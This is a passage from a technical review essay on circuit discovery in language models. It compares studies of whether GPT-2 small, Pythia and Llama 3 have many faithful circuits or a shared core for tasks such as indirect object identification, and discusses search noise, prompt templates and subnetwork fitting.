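Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, gave similar results. Its penalised IOI sheaves shared 39 of the 11,470 edges they used (0.34%), and for the "herself" or "himself" task, only 4 edges were in all 20 sheaves. But the IOI sheaves averaged 2,215 edges, more than twice as many as in GPT-2 small, and were right on only 79.6% of prompts. If the full model gets these prompts right, sheaves with that accuracy count as faithful only under a very generous tolerance. Average accuracy on the other tasks was between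 80% and 93%. The Pythia results make it less likely that GPT-2 small is a special case, but they are weaker evidence for several faithful circuits than the GPT-2 small results are.

### Three other ways to search

All of these sheaves came from one family of methods, with zero ablation. Chen and colleagues also tried ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, each time changing something that shouldn't matter if the task has a single circuit.

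By default, ACDC goes through the heads of a layer in numerical order. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so Chen and colleagues shuffled the order within each layer and kept the threshold fixed. With interchange ablation, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges and 90.8% accuracy. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 174 appeared in all of them. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and 87.5% accuracy, and 302 of 6,951 edges appeared in all of them.

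These figures show that ACDC doesn't always find the same circuit, but not that its circuits barely overlap. Under interchange ablation, about half of an average circuit was present in every run. For unpenalised DiscoGP, the share was 2%. ACDC always follows much the same greedy path, so the overlap between its circuits may reflect the search as much as the model. The type of ablation seems to matter too, because switching ACDC from interchange to zero ablation lowered the shared part from about half to about a seventh.

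EAP has no random step, but its top-ranked edges changed when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, keeping to names with the same number of tokens. The overlap fell as they kept more edges. They argue that a circuit for IOI shouldn't depend on whether the sentence is about John and Mary or Alice and Bob. But EAP's scores are rough estimates, and noise in them would change the ranking even if the model had only one circuit. The EAP circuits also did poorly on the task. The changes in ranking are evidence that EAP is unstable, and they add little to the case for several faithful circuits.

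Edge Pruning gave the most useful comparison. Its way of enforcing sparsity couldn't be combined with the overlap penalty, so any variety had to come from random seeds. It also uses interchange ablation, so any low overlap it finds can't be a peculiarity of zeroing. Chen and colleagues ran it with two objectives. The original objective measures how well the circuit matches the full model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The other measures only the task's answer, which for IOI means comparing the right name with the wrong one.

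| Task and objective | Lowest IoU between two circuits | Average edges | Edges in all circuits | Edges in any circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, full distribution | 0.34 | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| IOI, task answer only | 0.064 | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| Docstring, full distribution | 0.34 | 3,428 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 88.3% |
| Docstring, task answer only | 0.11 | 1,749 | 329 | 3,241 | 99.8% |

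The lowest overlap between circuits on IOI fell from 34% to 6.4% when the circuits had to match less of the output, with the model, prompts and search method unchanged. The search did not penalize overlap.

### Why the objective matters so much

The two objectives place very different demands on a circuit. When only two names count, the loss for a prompt is

−log [ p(Mary) / (p(Mary) + p(John)) ] = −log σ(z_Mary − z_John),

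where p is the probability the circuit gives a name and z is its logit. The loss depends on one number, the difference between two logits. Suppose a circuit gives "Mary" a probability of 2%, "John" 0.1% and "the" 60%. It would be useless for continuing the sentence, but it puts 95% of the two-name total on Mary and has a loss of only 0.05.

The original objective is the KL divergence from the full model's distribution p to the circuit's distribution q:

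Σ p(t) log [ p(t) / q(t) ],

summed over every token t, about 50,000 of them for GPT-2. It reaches zero only when all the probabilities match. The circuit above would do very badly, because the full model expects a name here and gives "the" far less than 60%. Many sets of edges can push one difference in the right direction, and far fewer can reproduce a whole distribution. The ten-component sum works the same way. Any three components give the right answer, but keeping 85% of the score takes nine of the ten.

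Researchers disagree about which objective is right. Yu and colleagues argued in their 2024 version of the DiscoGP paper that a circuit should have to match the model only on the task, not across the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues likewise think that the high overlap under the original objective makes circuits look more stable than they are, because they have to keep edges that maintain the general shape of the output. The Docstring results lend this some support. Matching the full distribution took almost twice as many edges and lowered task accuracy from 99.8% to 88.3%.

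A rough calculation suggests that shared background edges could explain most or all of the higher overlap. Two IOI circuits with 320 edges each and an IoU of 6.4% share about 38 edges and together use about 602. The circuits that match the full distribution have about 179 more edges on average. Suppose that all 179 are general background, the same in every circuit, and that the part that chooses the name varies as much as before. The IoU would then be (38 + 179) / (602 + 179), or 28%, compared with the observed 34%. For Docstring, the same calculation gives 42%, more than the 34% observed. So the higher overlap doesn't show that the name-choosing part varies any less between circuits. It is still an open question whether the extra edges really are shared background, but comparing them directly could settle it.

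The task-only objective also has a drawback, which is that a circuit can get the right answer in ways the full model might never use. The circuit doesn't have to match how strongly the full model prefers Mary or which other tokens it gives high probability. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small arrives at its actual output has reason to require more than a correct ranking of two names. An intermediate objective, such as matching the full model's logit difference on every prompt, would ignore the irrelevant tokens but still require the right strength of preference. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test, which would probably be the most informative one to add.

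The answer therefore depends on the definition of "faithful". If a circuit only has to pick the right name, GPT-2 small has many faithful circuits with little overlap, under both zero and interchange ablation. If it has to reproduce the model's full output, the circuits still aren't unique, but even the two least similar IOI circuits from Edge Pruning share a third of their edges.

### Sets of heads in Llama 3

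GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are much smaller than current models, and the tasks are narrow. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) looked for sufficient sets of attention heads in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It used three broad kinds of task: mathematical problems with worked solutions, syntax questions and commonsense questions.

Their method gives each head a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. The model's weights stay fixed and all the MLPs stay on while gradient descent tunes the gates so that the model predicts the target text as well as possible. A head that has no effect on the task would get an arbitrary gate value, so they tune the gates further in two runs from the same starting point, one with a slight push towards 1 and the other with a slight push towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open despite the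 push towards 0, interfering if its gate stays closed despite the push towards 1, and irrelevant if its gate follows the push in both runs.

They repeated this with 10 random seeds for every combination of model and task. The table gives the percentage of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, as a range over the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one seed |
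|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

On syntax, about 26% of heads had a facilitation score this high overall. If the same heads scored this high in every seed, both columns would read 26%. If the high-scoring heads were random in each seed, about 95% of heads would score this high at least once and almost none would every time. The actual figures are much closer to the random case. On mathematics, by contrast, about 53% of heads had high facilitation scores, and a large share of those did so in every seed. Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs a wider range of heads because it combines many steps, which would leave fewer ways to do without any one head.

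They conclude that these models contain several sufficient sets of heads with low overlap. The variation between seeds supports this, and no penalty pushed the sets apart. But they infer the low overlap from that variation and don't report the IoU for pairs of sets. Their gates can also leave a head partly on. The sets aren't complete circuits either, because the MLPs are always on. The variety is more striking because heads are a coarser unit than edges, and the IOI sheaves differed much less in their nodes than in their edges.

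Nam and colleagues also checked whether the heads that vary between fits overlap with those other researchers had identified by swapping signals between prompts. For one of the 3-billion-parameter models, they recorded each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head might belong to one sufficient set but not another. The previously identified types of head scored much higher than the rest. So the alternative sets include heads with known functions, although a single fit can miss some of them.

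Many heads also helped in some seeds and hindered in others. On syntax, between 51% and 59% of heads interfered in at least one seed, but at most 0.2% interfered in every seed. Together with the facilitation figures, this means that at least 19% of the heads in each model, and up to 29% in some, did both across the ten seeds. Whether a head helps with the task depends on which other heads are on. The same kind of dependence could explain why GPT-2 small fails at IOI after losing one sheaf, even though almost all of another remains.

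## Do the different circuits share an essential core?

Two circuits can differ in most of their edges and still depend on the same few. If every circuit for a task shared a small core that accounted for most of its performance, the differences between circuits would matter much less. Chen and colleagues deny that IOI has an indispensable core. Makou, Niu and colleagues, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, find a shared core for a copying task. In their models above 70 million parameters, the edges that most circuits have in common recover almost all of a circuit's performance. The two groups mean different things by a core, and Chen and colleagues' measurements support the existence of a core more than their conclusion suggests.

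### Eleven edges in every sheaf

The 20 IOI sheaves that Chen and colleagues found with the overlap penalty have 11 edges in common, even though the penalty discourages reusing edges. The first two sheaves share 213 edges, the first five share 41, and the first eleven share 17. The number falls to 11 with the sixteenth sheaf and stays there through the last four. If each of these 11 edges had a 90% chance of appearing in any one sheaf, independently of the others, all 11 would appear in four more sheaves only about 1% of the time.

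With only the 11 shared edges left and everything else set to zero, the model still gets over 90% of IOI prompts right. The full sheaves average 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, so the other 918 or so edges add less than ten percentage points. The low overlap between these sheaves therefore comes mostly from edges that add little to the score. Chen and colleagues come close to saying this in an appendix, where they suggest that the shared edges could be "highly robust or essentially indispensable components".

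Eleven edges have only 2,048 subsets, few enough to test them all. The smallest subset that still did the task well had three edges, which form a single path:

input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output.

MLP 0 is the MLP in the first layer, and head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting layers and heads from zero. This is the sheaf that gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right on its own.

### What three edges can compute

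The following account of how the path works is inferred from its wiring and the known behaviour of head 10.7, not measured.

In the three-edge sheaf, the head's query and key inputs, which normally determine which positions it attends to, are all zero, so it spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. MLP 0 processes each position separately, so it can't combine information from different words. The head's output is therefore an average over the words in the prompt. It depends on which words occur and how often, and hardly at all on their order, apart from whatever MLP 0 passes on from the position signal in the input.

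*Copy Suppression* (2023) identifies head 10.7 as one of two "negative heads" in GPT-2 small. When the model is already predicting a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. In the three-edge sheaf, the head can't pick out a word, so it should lower the score of every word in the prompt, especially those that occur more often.

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, including one "Mary" and two "John"s. Suppose that full attention to either name would lower that name's score by s. Each token gets 1/14 of the attention, so

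score(Mary) − score(John) = −s/14 + 2s/14 = s/14.

The head suppresses "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. The order of the names doesn't matter, so this works on both ABBA and BABA prompts. It would fail if the head suppressed "Mary" more than twice as strongly as "John", or if the other words in the prompt favoured "John". Such cases could account for the 13% of prompts that the sheaf gets wrong.

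In the intact model, by contrast, the name movers have already raised Mary's score by layer 10, so head 10.7 attends mainly to "Mary" and pushes the score back down. Wang and colleagues therefore called it a negative name mover. If the inference is right, the smallest IOI sheaf gets the right answer from a head that normally lowers that answer's score. The path would then be sufficient for the task and present in all 20 sheaves, but not part of how GPT-2 small normally does it.

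If this account is right, the sheaf should do no better than chance on "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", where each name occurs twice. Scrambling the words of a normal prompt should hardly affect the sheaf's answers. A name that doesn't appear in the prompt, such as Susan, should usually score higher than both Mary and John, because the head never suppresses it. The usual scoring would miss this failure because it compares only the two names in the prompt.

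### Cutting the path and banning it

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, based on experiments in which they cut these edges in the full model and left all the others on. Within the three-edge sheaf, however, each edge is indispensable, because cutting any one disconnects the input from the output.

| Edges cut from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
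| Input to MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 to head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 to output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

None of these edges is individually necessary, but the results for pairs are strange. The edges lie in series, so the first cut already breaks the path and a second shouldn't matter, yet it causes a further drop of about 68 percentage points. By the interaction measure from Gong and colleagues, the last two edges have an interaction of 68.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 68.1 points, as if each were a backup for the other.

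Part of the explanation could be that these edges also affect the rest of the model. For example, after the edge between head 10.7 and the output is cut, the head can still influence the answer through the MLP in its own layer and through layer 11, which contains the other negative head, 11.10. *Copy Suppression* explains that 11.10 often backs up 10.7, because 11.10 can suppress a word that 10.7 fails to suppress. This could make the effect of one cut depend on another. But it doesn't explain why the model then scores the wrong name above the right one on more than two thirds of prompts. Both heads lower the right name's score in the intact model, so weakening them should, if anything, help. It also doesn't explain why every pair of cuts does almost exactly as much damage as all three. Repeating the test with logit differences and with interchange ablation would show whether the effect is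 real or a peculiarity of zeroing these edges.

Cutting all three edges out of the penalised IOI sheaves lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges from the start, the search no longer found any sheaf with more than 80% accuracy on IOI. A failed search doesn't prove that no such sheaf exists. Still, the three edges are a core by any ordinary standard, because they do most of the task by themselves and the known sheaves fail without them.

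Chen and colleagues kept the three edges banned but searched for sheaves separately for ABBA and BABA prompts. They found accurate ones with fewer than 3.5% of the model's edges, and concluded that the path looks essential only if one treats IOI as a single task.

But splitting IOI by name order makes the task much easier, because it allows a shortcut that mixing the orders is meant to rule out. With the order fixed, always picking the first name, or always picking the second, gets every prompt right, and the circuit never has to detect that a name occurs twice. One could check whether the ABBA sheaf uses this shortcut by running it on BABA prompts, where a first-name rule would get nearly everything wrong.

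*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* provides some independent support for treating different prompt forms separately. It reports that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, and argues that no single circuit can explain a task that can appear in countless templates. GPT-2 small might therefore handle the two name orders in partly different ways. But it gets both right without being given the order in advance, and two sheaves that each assume a fixed order would leave out whatever allows it to do that.

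### Why the complements fail

In the least-overlapping pair of IOI sheaves, the first sheaf's complement fails even though it contains all but 96 of the second sheaf's edges. Either the second sheaf needs those 96 edges, or the rest of the complement interferes with it.

Two tests would distinguish these explanations. One is to run the second sheaf alone without the 96 shared edges. If it fails, it needs at least some of those edges. If it still works, interference must have caused the complement to fail. The other test is to put the 96 edges back into the first sheaf's complement. If that restores the right answers, removing those edges caused the failure.

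Chen and colleagues' results for the three-edge path amount to a small version of both tests on the series of 20 sheaves. Removing the path lowers the sheaves' accuracy to about chance, so they depend on at least some of the shared edges. The path is 86.7% accurate when all other edges are off. The complements of the reduced sheaves contain the path and more than 31,000 other edges, but their accuracy averages only 48.2%, which is also strong evidence of interference.

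The account of head 10.7 above would explain this interference. Once the other edges are on, the head receives queries and keys again, so it stops spreading its attention evenly and can no longer count names.

The complement test may also partly explain why all 20 sheaves contain the path. The search rewards sheaves whose complements fail, and cutting these three edges is enough to break the full model. Repeating the ban on the path without that reward would show whether accurate sheaves for mixed IOI need the path.

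### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues studied a simpler task, literal sequence copying. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The words are unrelated in meaning, so the model can only get the answer by finding the earlier sequence and copying the word that followed it.

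They varied word frequency by sorting words into four bands according to how often each occurs in the Pythia models' training text, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The copying rule was the same throughout. For each condition, they ran ACDC with interchange ablation three times, using fresh words, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits (5 conditions × 5 models × 3 runs).

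Circuits from different bands had an average IoU of 37% to 76%, depending on the model. This is far more overlap than among the IOI sheaves, as one might expect when the search has to match the model's full output. Circuits from the same band overlapped by one to three percentage points more, a small but statistically reliable difference. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. Someone who compared only the edges could easily conclude that these models have special circuitry for rare words.

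To test whether the circuits share an essential core, Makou and colleagues started with the strict core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added the edges found in only one condition's circuit and measured how much accuracy improved in each condition. The average gain in the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain in the edges' own condition, whereas edges specialised for rare words, for example, should mainly help with rare words. Adding the same number of random edges improved accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

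About nine in ten of these band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three runs for their band. They still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zeroing also left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so that test could hardly have detected an advantage.

The strict core alone kept only 14% to 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, depending on the model. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four models above 70 million parameters.

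The strict core also contains heads that were already part of the standard account of how transformers copy a sequence. In that account, some heads record which word came before each position, and later heads, called induction heads, use this record to find the earlier match and copy the next word. Both kinds of head were unusually common in the core. In Pythia-1B, the core included every head that Makou and colleagues classed as an induction head. The core is therefore much more likely than the three-edge IOI path to be part of the model's normal mechanism.

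Removing a circuit also nearly always destroyed the behaviour. The rest of the model gave no correct answers for 69 of the 75 circuits, and at most 0.44% correct answers for the others. Guessing would almost never succeed, since the answer could be any token in the vocabulary. If the models had a complete spare copying route that shared nothing with the circuit, we should expect it to produce the right answer at least sometimes, unless the remaining edges interfere with it.

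Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" despite a nearer noun that matches the wrong verb. They extracted another 75 circuits. In the three bands they could match for word length, the band-specific edges helped other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own. The edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, and the strict core again did much worse. The circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, so the size difference found in the copying task may be specific to that task.

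### Does the same function mean the same mechanism?

The transfer tests don't establish the single mechanism claimed in the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. A model could have two separate copying routes that both work for every word, and ACDC might happen to select one for rare words and the other for common words. Each circuit would then transfer perfectly to the other band, even though the two had different mechanisms. Good transfer therefore shows that circuits are interchangeable in function, but not that they share a mechanism.

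A positive control helps to show what the tests can detect. Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which to use. One rule requires the model to copy a token from the prompt, while the other requires it to ignore most of the prompt and look up the answer in a table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged copying but not table lookup, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

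The circuits for the two rules in these six models had an average IoU of 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. So the transfer test can fail when two circuits compute different things. But the two rules give different answers to the same prompt, so they are not a case of redundancy, in which different routes lead to the same answer. A better control for redundancy would be a model with two known copying routes, each sufficient by itself.

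The interchange interventions have a similar limit. Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, inserted it into another, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. Models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But they report these scores for the layer where the swap worked best, which was always in roughly the last fifth of the network, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The result shows that the models represent answers in the same way for rare and common words, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they find those answers in the same way.

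Makou and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they list three possible sources of variety: an unstable search, several minimal circuits with the same function, and several independent pathways in the model. They consider the first two well supported. They consider the third possible but unproven, and say that only targeted removal of several circuits could provide specific evidence for it.

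### Edges in all circuits or in most of them

The two groups disagree partly because they count differently. Chen and colleagues require an edge to be in all 20 sheaves, whereas the 99% result from Makou and colleagues requires it to be in only three of five circuits. If each search had an independent 90% chance of including a certain edge, that edge would be in all 20 sheaves only 12% of the time, but in at least three of five circuits 99% of the time. Requiring an edge to be in every circuit therefore excludes many edges that are important but occasionally replaceable.

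The majority rule has the opposite problem, because it can produce a working core even when no edge is essential. If an OR gate has two interchangeable edges and each of five circuits includes one of them at random, one edge must appear in at least three circuits. The majority core therefore always contains exactly one of the gate's edges, which is enough for the gate to work. The strict core contains one only if all five circuits include the same edge, which happens one time in sixteen. A model with many such gates would have a majority core that worked well and a strict core that failed, which is the pattern Makou and colleagues found.

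The majority core can also be almost as large as the circuits. On the agreement task, it had between 28 and 367 edges, depending on the model, while the circuits averaged between 30 and 386. A core that large can easily perform like a circuit. The 99% figure is good evidence that the circuits share a set of edges, but it doesn't show that any of those edges is indispensable.

A core also seems able to do more when one keeps whole components instead of only the core's own edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, which Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. The strict core for copying had an accuracy of 12% to 62% with only its own edges and 51% to 99% at source level. In one model the difference was 85 percentage points. They consider the source-level scores inflated because the test turns on many edges that ACDC rejected. The difference also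 means that much of what the strict core lacks is outgoing edges from components it already contains. Similarly, the IOI sheaves shared many components but few edges.

Applying the majority rule to the 20 IOI sheaves would be useful. In the series without the penalty, each edge that appears at all is in three of the 20 sheaves on average, so the set of edges found in more than half of them is probably much smaller than a typical sheaf. If those edges alone scored as well as the full sheaves, the sheaves would have a common core in Makou and colleagues' sense. If they scored only slightly better than the 11 edges in the strict core, the remaining accuracy would have to come from edges that vary between sheaves.

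## Could the search itself produce the variety?

Chen and colleagues take the low overlap between their sheaves as evidence about the model, but the searches could cause some of it. Each search uses only a sample of prompts, and another sample might produce a different circuit. The prompts might also mix several tasks that the model handles differently. A learned mask might also assemble a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use.

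### Noise from the sample of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance for a task as its average effect over every prompt the task could include. A search has to estimate that average from a limited sample. To measure how much the effect varies between prompts, they replaced the signals in GPT-2 small one edge and one prompt at a time. The tasks were IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a number above 45. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and for EAP's quick estimates it was often larger than the mean.

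Averaging over many prompts shrinks this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts is typically off by about 10%, and the average over 1,000 by about 3%. Even errors this small can change the circuit, because the search applies a cutoff. Suppose a search keeps the 100 edges with the highest scores. Sixty edges always make the list, and the other 40 come from a group of 80 with nearly equal scores. Two searches will then share the 60 edges and, on average, 20 of the others, for an IoU of 80 / 120, or 67%. This overlap could occur even if the network had a single mechanism.

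Méloux and colleagues measured how much real circuits change by running EAP-IG on 100 datasets, each made by resampling the original prompts with replacement. They also ran it on new datasets from the same source and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives averages over three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement) and three models (GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2). The paraphrasing row excludes subject–verb agreement.

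| What changed | Average IoU between circuits | Prompts where the circuit's answer differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 56% | 44% |
| New datasets | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 80% | 15% |

They suggest 80% under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, so the average circuit falls well short. The gap between the first two rows is odd, because statisticians resample data to imitate collecting new data, and the two procedures should give similar figures for datasets of the same size. The experiments may have differed in some other way.

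Changing the settings of the search had an even larger effect. On Greater-Than, one combination of settings for the instruction-tuned Llama model gave a circuit whose IoU with the most typical circuit was only 8.6%. The seven IOI circuits for this model also differed widely, but they had only 3 to 12 edges. Their answers differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of prompts, so they can't show that the model has several faithful circuits.

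Méloux and colleagues caution that instability does not prove a circuit is non-identifiable. A circuit is non-identifiable if no amount of data could single it out from its rivals. Instability would be expected in that case, but it could also come from small samples or rough estimates, which better methods might fix.

### Better estimates, and a guarantee

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives some evidence that better methods help. EAP-IG multiplies its average gradient by the total change in the edge's signal, as if the signal changed by the same amount in every step from the corrupted prompt to the normal one. The paper's own method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), uses the actual change in each step:

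EAP-IG score = (total change) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = Σ (change in step k) × (gradient in step k).

In a simplified version of an example from the paper, signal A changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG gives it 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9. Signal B changes by 1 in each step, with a gradient of 1/3 throughout, so its true effect and both its scores are 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect. The paper proves that CEAP always ranks edges in the right order when their effects simply add up.

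The test used four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits CEAP found on different samples overlapped more than those EAP-IG found, or about as much, and neither method's circuits were consistently more faithful. Both methods used the same models and prompts, so some of the variety in EAP-IG's circuits must come from its scoring formula.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with unstable edges by leaving them out. They run a search many times, each time dropping every prompt with probability p. An edge gets in if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and stays out if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the procedure makes no decision, and the final circuit doesn't contain the edge. These decisions survive any r changes to the dataset, where a change means adding, removing or swapping a prompt, and

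r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

The formula holds because a changed prompt can affect only the runs that include it. A run leaves out all r changed prompts with probability pʳ, so the changes can lower the share of runs that include an edge by at most 1 − pʳ. The edge keeps its majority of runs as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and rearranging this inequality gives the formula. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but each run then uses only about 1% of the prompts.

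With EAP-IG as the underlying search, certified circuits for GPT-2 small had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. Many edges in ordinary EAP-IG circuits therefore seem to depend on the choice of prompts and contribute little.

The guarantee doesn't mean the circuit is unique. If a model had two complete circuits and the search always found the same one, the procedure would certify that one without revealing the other. If the search found each circuit about half the time, no edge in only one of them would reach the threshold, so the certified circuit would contain at most the edges they share.

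Prompt sampling can't explain the variety among Chen and colleagues' sheaves, because their repeated searches without the overlap penalty differed only in their random starting values. Noise of any kind is also a poor explanation for circuits that work. It can add idle edges or remove useful ones, but it won't normally produce a sheaf that gets nearly every IOI prompt right. In the ten-component sum, noise might determine which three components the search returns, but it doesn't create the alternatives.

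### Several tasks in one dataset

Collecting more prompts reduces sampling noise but does not remove differences between templates, the fixed sentence patterns that researchers fill with names or nouns. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examines these differences by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that matched the templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups.

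In one case, a circuit from one template hurt performance on another. The two prompts were "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an IoU of 12.6%. The table shows the model's probability for the right verb form minus its probability for the wrong one, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
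|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like …" | 35.3 | 33.6 | 25.7 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 12.0 | 7.2 | −22.4 |

The circuit from the second prompt worked fairly well on the first, but the circuit from the first made the model prefer the wrong verb form on the second.

These prompts arguably pose different problems. The next verb has to agree with the first noun in the first prompt and with the last noun in the second, as in "The teachers the parent likes". A rule that used only the most recent noun would always get the second right and would often fail on the first. We call both subject–verb agreement, but that doesn't mean the model should handle them the same way.

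Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) found something similar for IOI in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they traced the flow of information in a single run of the model, without replacing any signals, and the circuits for individual prompts clustered into recurring "prompt families". This makes it less likely that template dependence is an artifact of EAP and related methods.

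The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says that finding a complete circuit for a task is impossible because there are countless templates. But if prompts fall into a few recurring families, one could describe a circuit for each family and combine them, however many templates there are. Franco and colleagues likewise propose describing circuits for groups of prompts instead of whole tasks.

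The size of the effect also seems to vary a lot. In two dense models trained on code, circuits for prompts with different templates had an average IoU of 37% to 42%. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the edges, so random sets of that size would have had an IoU of about 2.7%. The study by Méloux and colleagues also suggests a smaller effect, since paraphrasing changed the circuits less on average than resampling did, although *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* cites it for the claim that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits. However, Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before building each circuit, which would hide some of the differences between prompts.

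Template dependence is a good explanation for differences between circuits found on different sets of prompts, but it doesn't explain why sheaves for the same set differ. If the 15 IOI templates that Chen and colleagues used were equally common and a sheaf could only guess on one of them, its accuracy would fall by about 3.3 percentage points. The worst of the 20 penalised sheaves was right on 98.8% of prompts, so each sheaf must be able to handle every template. If each template had a single circuit of its own, every sheaf would have to contain all 15 circuits, and any two sheaves would overlap heavily. Mixing templates should therefore make the sheaves more alike.

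### Subnetworks of random networks

Fitting is the most serious of the three explanations. Learning a mask is a form of training, because gradient descent adjusts thousands of switches until the remaining network gives the right answers.

The search can choose from about 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ different sets of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small. If each set picked one of the two names at random on every prompt, we would expect at least one set to get 6,400 prompts right by luck. This calculation greatly overstates how much a mask could fit, because prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together, and most sets of edges would always favour the same kind of name. But it shows why high accuracy on the prompts used in the search isn't enough to rule out luck.

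Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) showed in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* how powerful this kind of training can be. They gave an image classifier random weights and never changed them, using gradient descent only to choose which weights to keep. They tested the resulting subnetwork on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. The full random network would be right about one time in a thousand, but the subnetwork was as accurate as a somewhat smaller type of network with normally trained weights.

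*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) also proves that, for any target network within certain limits on its inputs and weights, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that does roughly as well. With enough random weights, some will do nearly the same job as each weight in the target, but this can take a very large random network.

*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Rajput and colleagues, 2020) shows that a much smaller random network is enough, because several random weights can add up to a target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.41 and the random weights are 0.81, −0.52, 0.33, −0.27, 0.12 and −0.94. None of them is very close to 0.41, but 0.81 − 0.52 + 0.12 = 0.41. The number of possible sums doubles with each extra weight, so halving the error takes only a fixed number of extra weights. For a target network of width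 d and depth l, the random network has to be twice as deep and wider by a factor that grows with log(dl).

In these cases the subnetwork does a task that the intact network doesn't. So even if part of a network can do a task with everything else switched off, the network may not use that part for the task.

The results don't carry over directly to language-model circuits. They concern masks over individual weights, of which GPT-2 small has about 124 million, whereas an edge mask has only 32,491 switches, each of which turns a whole connection on or off. The original form of DiscoGP, which also prunes individual weights, is more exposed to the problem than the edge-only version that Chen and colleagues used. Also, the intact GPT-2 small gets IOI right, so it must contain at least one mechanism for it, but that doesn't mean the model uses all 20 sheaves. It may not use the three-edge IOI sheaf,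 for example, which seems to rely on a head that normally lowers the right answer's score.

### A control with nothing to find

Researchers can measure the effect of fitting by running the same search on a network that can't do the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should do this routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for chance results, so some regions seemed to respond.

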